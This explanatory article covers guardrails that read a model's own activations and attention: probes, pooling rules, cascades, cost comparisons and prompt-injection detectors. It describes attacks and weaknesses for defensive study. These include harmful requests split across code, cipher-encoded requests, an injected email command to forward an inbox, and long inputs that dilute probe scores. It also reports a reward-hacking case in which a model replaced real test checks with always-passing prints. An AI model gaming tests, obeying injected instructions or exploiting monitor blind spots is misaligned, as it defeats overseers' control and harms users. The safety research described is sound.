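# Building a model's guardrails from its own internals: methods, savings and risks

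## What is a guardrail built from a model's own internals?

A guardrail is a mechanism outside an AI model's ordinary output that blocks, changes or escalates unsafe requests, answers or actions. In a chatbot it might stop a request for help with a cyberattack; in a robot it might halt the arm before it knocks over a glass. Many guardrails use a second AI model that reads the same conversation, or looks at the same scene, and judges it. A guardrail built from a model's own internals uses numbers that the guarded model, the one being checked, already computes while producing its answer. These numbers replace some or all of the second model's work. The method is already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs detectors of this kind in Gemini, Google's main language model.

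### From input to output

These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list, often thousands of numbers long, then passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how every layer computes an update and adds it to the list. The vectors, or lists of numbers, that the network computes at each layer are its activations. By the middle of the stack, the updates have added information from the earlier words to the vector at the position of "lock".

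Attention heads do the mixing. A head sets how much each position draws on the other positions (in a language model, only on those up to that point). It computes a "query" vector $q_i$ for the current position and a "key" vector $k_j$ for each position it may draw on, compares them, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

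Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. At the position of "lock", one head might give "pick" a weight of 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 over the other words. It then combines information from these words in those proportions. A second block in each layer processes every position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

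A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, works in much the same way. Typically, an image of 224 by 224 pixels is split into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and each patch becomes a token beside those of the instruction (Bendikas, Dijkman and colleagues, 2025, *Focusing on What Matters*). The model then produces movements instead of words. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes a robot model of the same name, in which a vision-language model is joined to a smaller transformer, the "action expert", that produces 50 movement steps at a time. The action expert's positions draw on the image and the instruction, but the image and instruction positions never draw on the action expert's. The action expert's attention weights therefore form a map of the camera image, with high values on the patches that a head draws on while the model computes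 the next movement.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one layer and one position. The probe has one weight for each number in $x$, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The product $w \cdot x$ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the guardrail acts.

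For example, if $x = (2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$, $w = (1.2, 0.4, -0.6)$ and $b = -1.0$, then $w \cdot x = 2.4 - 0.4 - 0.3 = 1.7$. Adding $b$ gives 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67. The guardrail flags this input if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it pass if the threshold is 0.8. A second input, $x = (0.5, 1.0, 1.5)$, gives $w \cdot x + b = 0.1 - 1.0 = -0.9$ and a score of about 0.29, so it passes at both thresholds.

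To find $w$ and $b$, engineers collect examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the guarded model, and store the activations. They then adjust the probe until its scores fit the labels, without changing the guarded model. Kramár and colleagues take the activations from a layer in the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages the results over all the tokens of a prompt.

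The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted one to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, one of those networks, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, so a very small classifier can succeed on activations where it would fail on raw input.

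Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its own predictions. A guardrail can work without that evidence as long as the correlation holds. But a probe may rely on something that merely accompanied harm in the training examples, such as a certain vocabulary, and it will then misclassify harmless inputs that contain that vocabulary or harmful ones that don't.

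### What the guardrail reads, when, and what follows

Guardrails differ in which of the model's internals they read. A probe may read one layer or several. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) combines all tokens and all layers, on the grounds that different layers encode different information, while *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects individual neurons across the layers. Other guardrails read attention. The robot collision filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention weights of a single head to find the object the arm is heading for, and needs no trained probe.

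It also matters when the guardrail reads the model's internals. A check on the input can stop the system before the user sees a single token, as Meyoyan and Del Corro note. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safeguards for Anthropic's model Claude, describes attackers who scattered fragments of a harmful question through a piece of computer code and told the model to put it together. Such attacks often became detectable only once the model had begun to answer, so the paper's probes score the exchange token by token while the model writes. For a robot, the natural time to check is each control step, when the arm receives its next command. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, that happens 20 times a second.

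When the score crosses the threshold, the simplest response is to block, which means the system returns a refusal. The system can also escalate the case to a slower, more accurate check. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, in which the first check runs on everything and the second runs only on escalated cases. The first check can be crude, since a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't deny the user an answer. A moving robot arm needs a different response, because it must receive some command at the next step. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's command $u_{\text{vla}}$ with the closest safe one, the $u$ that minimises $\|u - u_{\text{vla}}\|^2$ while satisfying a constraint that keeps the gripper clear of the obstacle. If the model's own command is already safe, it stays unchanged. The filter of Park and colleagues corrects commands on the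 same principle and falls back on an emergency stop when no safe command exists.

These methods only read a model's internals, so they don't change what the model computes. Steering instead alters the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example by adding or subtracting a multiple of a probe's direction $w$.

### The alternatives

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár and colleagues judge current techniques not robust enough to rely on, and Meyoyan and Del Corro add that too much safety training can degrade a model's general abilities. For robots, Hu and colleagues object that retraining a model to behave safely is expensive and requires safe real-world data that are laborious to collect. Such retraining also usually treats safety as a penalty to weigh against success at the task, which makes collisions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

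A second option is an external classifier, a separate model that judges the guarded model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's first system of this kind, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a classifier as capable as the guarded model could double the cost of running the model. The extra cost brings some independence, because the classifier has its own weights and its developers can improve or replace it without changing the guarded model.

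In robotics, the counterpart is a separate vision-language model that processes images of the scene. AEGIS, a system by Hu and colleagues, gives such a model the instruction and a camera image and prompts it to name the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". A detector then finds the carton in the image, and depth data give its position in space. This kind of reasoning is slow, running at about one pass per second according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). A robot running at 20 control steps per second would therefore execute about 20 commands between passes. According to Park and colleagues, existing filters typically run the vision-language model only once, at the start of a task, and so lose track of anything that moves afterwards.

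### How to count a guardrail's errors

A guardrail can flag something harmless or let something harmful through. Suppose that one checks 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail does not flag, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate.

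Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in this table, so even a 2% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the guardrail catches 80. It also flags about 20,000 harmless ones, or 250 for every harmful request it catches. A guardrail that refuses requests without a further check therefore needs a false positive rate well below 2%. The first stage of a cascade can have a higher rate because a later stage checks what it flags.

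Researchers often report a third figure, the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful cases at the very low false positive rates that a deployed system has to meet.

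### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a language model write access to the tests that graded its code. During training, the model began replacing real checks with print statements that always passed. The researchers had deliberately made this possible but had not prompted the model to do it. A model can learn to exploit a guardrail in the same way if developers make a probe's score part of the reward.

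### Two reasons and three risks

Reading a model's internals is attractive mainly because it takes little extra computation. The model has already produced the activations, so only the probe needs to run. For a vector of 4,000 numbers, a linear probe performs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion. Internals may also contain information that the output lacks. A language model's answer can leave out information that its activations carry, and a robot's movement command is a handful of numbers that does not identify the object the arm is about to touch.

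Both advantages come from the close tie between the guardrail and the model it guards, and so do the risks. If an unusual input causes the model to misinterpret a scene or a sentence, a probe on the same activations may reflect the same mistake, so the guardrail fails when it is needed. An attacker may also look for an input that disrupts the model's behaviour and the guardrail's signal at the same time, whereas a separate classifier would be a second target. Further training can weaken the signal even if nobody intends it to, because changing the model's weights also changes its activations. A probe fitted to one version of the model may therefore be inaccurate on the next.

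## How does a probe detect harmful requests to a language model?

A linear probe scores each token, but a guardrail has to judge a whole prompt or conversation. It therefore needs a rule for combining the token scores, possibly hundreds of thousands of them, into a single number. Reviewers usually label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless without marking the words responsible, so the training data provide little information about how to combine the scores. The rule matters most when a short harmful request sits inside a long harmless text, such as one question about breaking into a server in the middle of several software repositories.

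### Ways of combining token scores

Let $z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$ be the raw score of token $t$, before the sigmoid, so that positive values point to harm. Let $T$ be the number of tokens. The simplest rule takes the mean:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t$$

An exponential moving average updates a running score $m_t$ with each token, so that the influence of earlier tokens fades. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast:

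$$m_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\, m_{t-1}, \qquad S_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t m_t$$

Taking the maximum means that the guardrail flags the text if the running score crosses the threshold at any point.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has its own heads, separate from the attention heads of the guarded model. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, a small two-layer network first converts each activation vector $x_t$ into a shorter vector $y_t$. Each head $h$ has a learned vector $q_h$, which sets how much a token counts, and a learned vector $v_h$, which scores it:

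$$S_{\text{att}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_t e^{q_h \cdot y_t}\,(v_h \cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{q_h \cdot y_t}}$$

Each head still computes an average over the text, but a weighted one. Because $q_h$ stays fixed, the software can keep running totals of the numerator and denominator and update the score at each new token without reprocessing earlier ones.

Two more rules give up the average over the whole text. The maximum per head, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, keeps only the highest token score for each head. The maximum of rolling means computes the weighted average inside a window of $w$ consecutive tokens, slides the window along the text and keeps the highest result:

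$$S_{\text{max}} = \sum_h \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t), \qquad S_{\text{roll}} = \sum_h \max_t \frac{\sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_h \cdot y_s}\,(v_h \cdot y_s)}{\sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_h \cdot y_s}}$$

Suppose harmless tokens each score −1, the tokens of a 20-token harmful passage each score +6, and the guardrail flags any total above 0. The probe has a single head, which gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The window is 10 tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.1. In the last column, the text is harmless, but one stray word, such as "exploit", scores +5 and gets no extra weight.

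| Rule | 100 tokens, the last 20 harmful | 10,000 tokens, the last 20 harmful | 10,000 harmless tokens, one scoring +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | −0.99 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 4.8 | −0.73 | −1.0 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.1 | 5.1 | −0.4 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6 | 6 | −0.4 |

The mean score detects the request in the short text but misses it in the long one, where 9,980 harmless tokens outweigh it. Learned weights delay this dilution but don't prevent it. The maximum score detects the request at any length, but it also flags the harmless text because of one word.

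Longer prompts also make that second error more likely. Suppose each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident. The plain maximum would then cross it for about 1% of harmless prompts of 1,000 tokens and over 99.9% of those of 900,000 tokens. A window makes such accidents rarer, because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together.

### The Gemini study

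In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested whether a probe trained on short texts would work on long ones. The training set contained only 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It included no long prompts, because storing and loading activations for up to a million tokens per example takes a lot of computing resources.

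The researchers built long test prompts by having Gemini name code repositories related to a query, then filling almost the whole context window with code from those repositories. They placed the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They removed every long attack whose query had appeared in training, which left 436. The harmless long prompts combined ordinary coding questions with code in the same way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other test sets contained "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how intruders got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

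The researchers deliberately used different kinds of harmless prompts for training, validation and testing. The training prompts came from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another, with only non-coding prompts in the validation set and only coding prompts in the test set. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points, kept the one with the lowest validation error and set its threshold on the validation data. The overall error is a weighted average of the error rates on the separate test sets. The weight is 5 for a miss rate, 2 for a false positive rate on hard negatives, and 50 for a false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

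| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Maximum per head | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
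| Maximum of rolling means | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |

The probes differ by a few percentage points on short attacks. The mean probe and the plain attention probe miss nearly all long attacks, though the attention probe looked like one of the best designs on short text. The probes that take a maximum find the long attacks, but the one with 20 heads also flags four out of five harmless long prompts. The probe that takes the maximum of rolling means avoids both failures, and the researchers selected it for their later experiments.

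Training on long prompts also solved the problem and gave the lowest error of any probe, but it took 22 times as much compute. The activations therefore contained the information the plain attention probe needed, and its weakness came from a mismatch between its rule and its training data. A test on nine public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, supports this reading. With activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B, the plain attention probe reached a median AUROC of 0.983 and the rolling version 0.979, so the window no longer gave an advantage.

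The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, it had produced its own maximum-based rules, and its best probe had an overall error of 2.53%. This is not distinguishable from the selected probe's 2.64%, because each probe did better about half the time when the researchers resampled their training runs.

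Whether a probe outperforms a large language model at this task depends on how heavily missed attacks count towards the error. The paper's text says a variant of the rolling probe outperforms every language model, but in the main results table that variant has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. An appendix repeats the comparison with misses weighted 1 instead of 5. There the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe's threshold changes with the weights, while a prompted model's yes-or-no answers stay the same. However, at the lower weight the selected probe misses 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%.

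Attacks that developed over several turns remained hard to detect under either weighting. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, and Flash missed 13.51%. The probe had only 41 such examples to learn from in its training set, but the gap may also reflect a limit of its design. A window over a few neighbouring tokens cannot combine weak hints from distant turns, except to the extent that the guarded model has already combined them in its activations.

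### Sending only the doubtful cases to a larger model

A probe's errors cluster near its threshold, so a cascade uses a larger model to check the prompts that score there. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$. The system passes a prompt that scores below $t_0$, flags one that scores above $t_1$, and sends anything in between to a prompted language model. With $t_0 = -2$ and $t_1 = 3$, for instance, it passes a prompt that scores −4, flags one that scores 5, and sends one that scores 1 to the larger model.

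To choose the thresholds, the researchers started with a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then gradually reassigned prompts to the probe, working inward from the highest and lowest scores. At each step they moved whichever threshold added less error per language model call avoided. The two thresholds can move by different amounts, which matters when a false alarm is much worse than a miss. Some steps reduced the error, because the probe was right more often than the language model on prompts with extreme scores.

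The best combination of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The combination's cost, as a percentage of using Flash alone, can be lower than this share if the prompts the probe is unsure about are shorter than average. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the more expensive Pro at every level of spending. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the large saving than for the small gain in accuracy.

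### When the maximum picks out the wrong words

Stray words like the one in the example above are a practical problem in fields where experts and attackers use the same terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations about chemical and biological weapons. Existing probes, including the one in Anthropic's production system, gave most weight to the few highest-scoring passages, so they raised false alarms on harmless biology questions full of sensitive terms. Adding harmless technical conversations to the training data had not fixed this.

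Their remedy requires more evidence. The probe first averages the raw scores over windows of 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$ for the window that ends at token $t$. During training it then averages the $K$ highest windows, a set written $\mathcal{T}_K$, where earlier designs let the top one dominate:

$$S_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t, \qquad K = 8$$

A second term in the training objective penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations, so that the probe's scores don't spike on a single word or phrase. He et al. don't apply this penalty to harmful conversations, because a real attack may have several separate parts and applying the penalty there weakened detection.

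At a false positive rate of 1%, the reported catch rate is 35.55% above that of strong earlier probes. The gain from the pooling rule alone looks smaller. On chemical-weapons data with the open model Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the top windows raised the score from 78.9% to 81.0% on a version of the AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. Repeated runs of the new method varied by 2.8 points, which is more than this gain. Because the windows overlap, the eight highest can be neighbours that together cover 23 tokens, so one dense technical sentence may be enough to produce a high average. Long professional discussions still caused false alarms.

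Google's rolling-means design scored only 70.1% in this comparison, well behind the earlier sliding-window probe at 78.9%. The conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, far fewer than Google's long prompts. The ranking of the rules thus changes with the task, and studies of still shorter texts show how much:

- In an audit of texts of at most 512 tokens, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that simply using the activations at the last token worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.952 against 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. The last token's activations can contain information from the whole text, because the guarded model's own attention has already gathered it.
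- A post by the research group EleutherAI, EleutherAI's *attention probes*, reports that the mean beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another.
- *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) concerns false statements in a model's answers, not harmful requests, but varied the length directly. On the model Mistral-Nemo, the maximum led the mean by 8.1 points when answers could run to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points at 1,024.

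Which probe works best also depends on whether it judges a finished answer or one still being written. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four probes on answers by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. On complete answers, the mean had the highest AUROC, 0.982, and a rolling rule reached 0.971. When the probes judged answers as the model wrote them, both caught about 91% of the harmful ones, but the mean wrongly flagged 8.1% of the safe answers and the rolling rule only 1.7%. The mean may have raised more false alarms because it is unsteady early in an answer, when it averages over only a few words.

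Guan and colleagues also ran two classifiers that read the text, and these were more accurate than the probes on complete answers, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996. The difference was larger at low false positive rates. Thresholds were set on separate data to flag 1% of safe answers, but the mean probe flagged 3.9% and the rolling probe 6.8%, while the better calibrated of the two text classifiers flagged 0.2%. A threshold chosen on one sample of harmless traffic may therefore produce several times the expected number of false alarms on another.

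### Choosing layers as well as tokens

A probe's designer also has to decide where in the model to look. The usual choice is the running vector to which each layer adds its update. In a study by He and colleagues, the updates from the blocks that process each position separately gave results 6.6 to 12 points higher than that vector in the chemical domain, depending on the model. In biology, the output of the attention blocks was better on two models out of three.

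SIREN, the detector by Jiao and colleagues, makes this choice automatically. At each layer, it averages the activations over all tokens and trains a linear probe on the average. The training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The numbers in the activation vector that keep substantial weights become that layer's "safety neurons". SIREN then scales each layer's neurons by how well that layer's probe did on validation data, joins them into one vector and trains a small neural network on it. For a guarded model with 4 billion parameters, SIREN adds 14 million.

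Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models that other developers had built by retraining the same underlying models. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. Over seven benchmarks, SIREN averaged 86.7% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 83.4% for the corresponding guard model. On the smallest Llama model, SIREN averaged 85.7% and the guard model 70.7%. SIREN had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the training portions of the same benchmarks, while the guard models ran as released. Stronger evidence comes from a benchmark of reasoning texts outside SIREN's training data, where it led by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter models. However, because SIREN averages over tokens, it has no protection against the dilution that made the mean probe fail on Gemini's long prompts.

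Meyoyan and Del Corro let the probe learn how to weight tokens and layers. The probe first combines the tokens within each layer into a summary vector, then combines these vectors across layers. They tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, with Llama 3.2 3B as the guarded model. Fixed pooling in both stages gave an F1 of 73.5%. A simple learned weight for each token and layer raised it to 80.5% and added about 100,000 parameters. Small attention blocks in both stages raised it to 84.5% with 35 million parameters, compared with 82.2% for a separate classifier with 780 million.

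### Inputs unlike the training data

Those figures come from test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on a different safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested them on ToxicChat, the attention probe fell from 84.5% to 72.9% and fixed pooling from 73.5% to 53.3%. Separate guard models did no better than the attention probe on ToxicChat, scoring 47.1% to 70.8%, so unfamiliar inputs are a problem for text classifiers too. The more expressive probe lost less, contrary to the intuition that a larger probe mainly memorises its training set.

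He and colleagues tested a more extreme change by encoding harmful requests with five ciphers, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing each letter with a number. With the original Llama 3.1, the probe's AUROC fell to about 60%, not far above guessing, because the model could not read the ciphers and its activations contained almost no information about the meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers and attached the old probe without retraining it. The AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% for plain text. The probe benefited from what the guarded model had learned, whereas a classifier that reads only the text would have to learn each cipher itself.

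### Using attention to spot injected instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker, not the user, gives the model a harmful instruction by hiding it in material the model reads while doing its job. For example, an email might contain a command for an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox. A classifier may mistake the command for ordinary text, but it can be detected from its effect on the model, which starts to follow instructions in the data instead of the user's.

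*Attention Tracker* (2024) looks for this shift in the guarded model's attention weights. Let $A^h(I)$ be the total weight that head $h$ gives to the user's instruction and $A^h(D)$ the weight that it gives to the data, both measured from the last position of the prompt. As Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, restate the method from its published code, each head has a focus score

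$$F^h = \frac{A^h(I)}{A^h(I) + A^h(D)}$$

If a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the instruction and 0.2 to a harmless email, its focus score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If an injected command changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.5, the score falls to 0.375. Only some heads react this way, so the method selects them beforehand using labelled examples. It keeps a head if its average score on normal prompts, minus four standard deviations, is above its average on attacks plus four standard deviations. At run time, the method averages the focus scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm if the result is too low. According to *Attention Tracker*, the selected heads also work on other datasets and attacks.

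Kawasaki and Lee tested that claim on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as a banking service and attackers plant instructions in the results. For most of the five families of small open models they tried, detection was close to guessing. They attribute this to the tools' long, structured output, which makes low focus an unreliable sign of an attack. A harmless bank statement of several pages can draw weight away from the original instruction because it is long. If it changed the head's weights to 0.2 and 0.6, the focus score would be 0.25, lower than under the attack above. Length thus causes false alarms here, as it does for the maximum. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, so it can reveal a broad failure but is too small to rank similar methods.

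Their own detector, AttnDA, uses every head and gives each a weight. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the weight is the difference between the head's average focus scores on attacks and on normal prompts, divided by the sum of the two variances:

$$w_h = \frac{\mu^h_{\text{attack}} - \mu^h_{\text{normal}}}{(\sigma^h_{\text{attack}})^2 + (\sigma^h_{\text{normal}})^2}$$

Heads that separate the two groups cleanly therefore get more weight. Heads whose focus on the instruction rises under attack also count, although the original method ignores them. Kawasaki and Lee found that these changes improved detection on benchmarks with agents and tools. A version that also modelled correlations between heads did worse and fell to chance on unfamiliar datasets. Every classifier they tried still transferred poorly to AgentDojo, so a developer would need labelled attacks from the system the detector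 is meant to protect.

Another successor, Rennervate (*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2025), works on single tokens. It combines attention features in two learned pooling steps to locate the injected words, so that the software can delete them and continue the task. In its developers' tests, it outperformed 15 commercial and academic alternatives. Reading attention weights, unlike reading activations, slows the model down. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights, so a detector that needs the weights prevents the model from using them, as *PVDetector* (2026) points out.

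## How much computation does reuse save?

A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a linear probe that reads all the layers of a larger guarded model. If the model has $L$ layers and each activation vector contains $d$ numbers, the probe has $Ld$ weights, and each weight again costs two operations:

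$$2Ld = 2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

The classifier needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe. The guarded model in this example is Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that needs about 54 billion operations per token. The classifier would add about 15% to that and the probe less than 0.001%. Even with twice as many layers and vectors twice as long, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, less than one five-thousandth of what the classifier needs.

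### What the formula leaves out

The 377,000 operations cover only running a finished probe. Training the probe also requires running the guarded model on every labelled example. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the exchanges they had generated for their external classifiers, and found that more data did not improve it.

Storing the activations is a bigger problem. The probe above reads about 188,000 numbers per token, so at two bytes each, a single exchange of 20,000 tokens takes up about 7.5 gigabytes. Recomputing activations slowed training far less than moving them out of the processors' fast memory and back, so the researchers recomputed them for each batch and tested several probes on it.

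A probe also fits only one model. In 2026, Anthropic ran a public competition in which people attacked safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 that resembled those on the newer Claude Fable 5. The company could use the same external classifier for both models, but it trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data. Fitting a linear probe is quick once the data exist, but developers have to refit and retest it for every new model.

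The formula also omits the second stage. In a cascade that starts with a probe, nearly all the computation goes into the external classifier that checks the escalated cases. The total computation therefore depends on how good the probe is, because a poor one escalates too many cases.

### How large a classifier can a probe replace?

A year earlier, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family with separate classifiers of four sizes, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). The classifiers used 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation as the guarded model. The researchers trained all the probes and classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They tested them only on the user's prompt, because prompts make up most of the text that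 a deployed model processes.

The researchers tried three probes. One averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and another took the highest value of an exponential moving average. For the third, they appended a suffix asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information and read the activations at the suffix's last token. The suffix can lead the model to collect the relevant information in one place, but the whole model has to process the extra tokens.

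They also tried a method between a probe and a separate classifier. It reuses the guarded model's computation up to the last layer, then runs a retrained copy of that layer, which completes the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still produces the answers, so the guarded model's behaviour does not change.

| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Comparable separate classifier |
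|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.1% | worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, exponential moving average | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe on a suffix | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | the 25% classifier |

Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so the figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative. The accuracy ranking was actually measured, using a version of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. Most of the information a classifier needs is evidently present before the last layer, and a linear probe extracts only part of it.

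The researchers then used each detector as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier as large as the guarded model as the second stage. The moving-average probe and the single retrained layer both cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. When the cascade was limited to less than 5% of the large classifier's computation, the probe was the better first stage because it needs so little. Human attackers wrote some of the test prompts, but they were working against other models with other safeguards, so the results don't show how a probe holds up against people who are trying to defeat it.

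In the same year, McKenzie and colleagues tested probes and cascades in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. One of their designs combines the token scores using softmax weights, so the tokens most indicative of high stakes count the most. This produces one score for a whole text, but a guardrail that can stop an answer midway needs a score at every token.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

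A streaming probe ends the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. To keep a single stray word from triggering this, Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on smoothed scores $\bar z_t$, each the average of the raw scores of the last 16 tokens. He and colleagues use the same window. Much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through. In deployment, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, so it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

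The labels cause a second problem, which smoothing does not solve. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to discuss producing a nerve agent. Because each label covers a whole conversation, the lesson appears in the training data once as harmful and once as harmless. An ordinary training objective therefore pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the lesson, even though the lesson is harmless.

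The remedy is to weight each position by how suspicious the probe already finds it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

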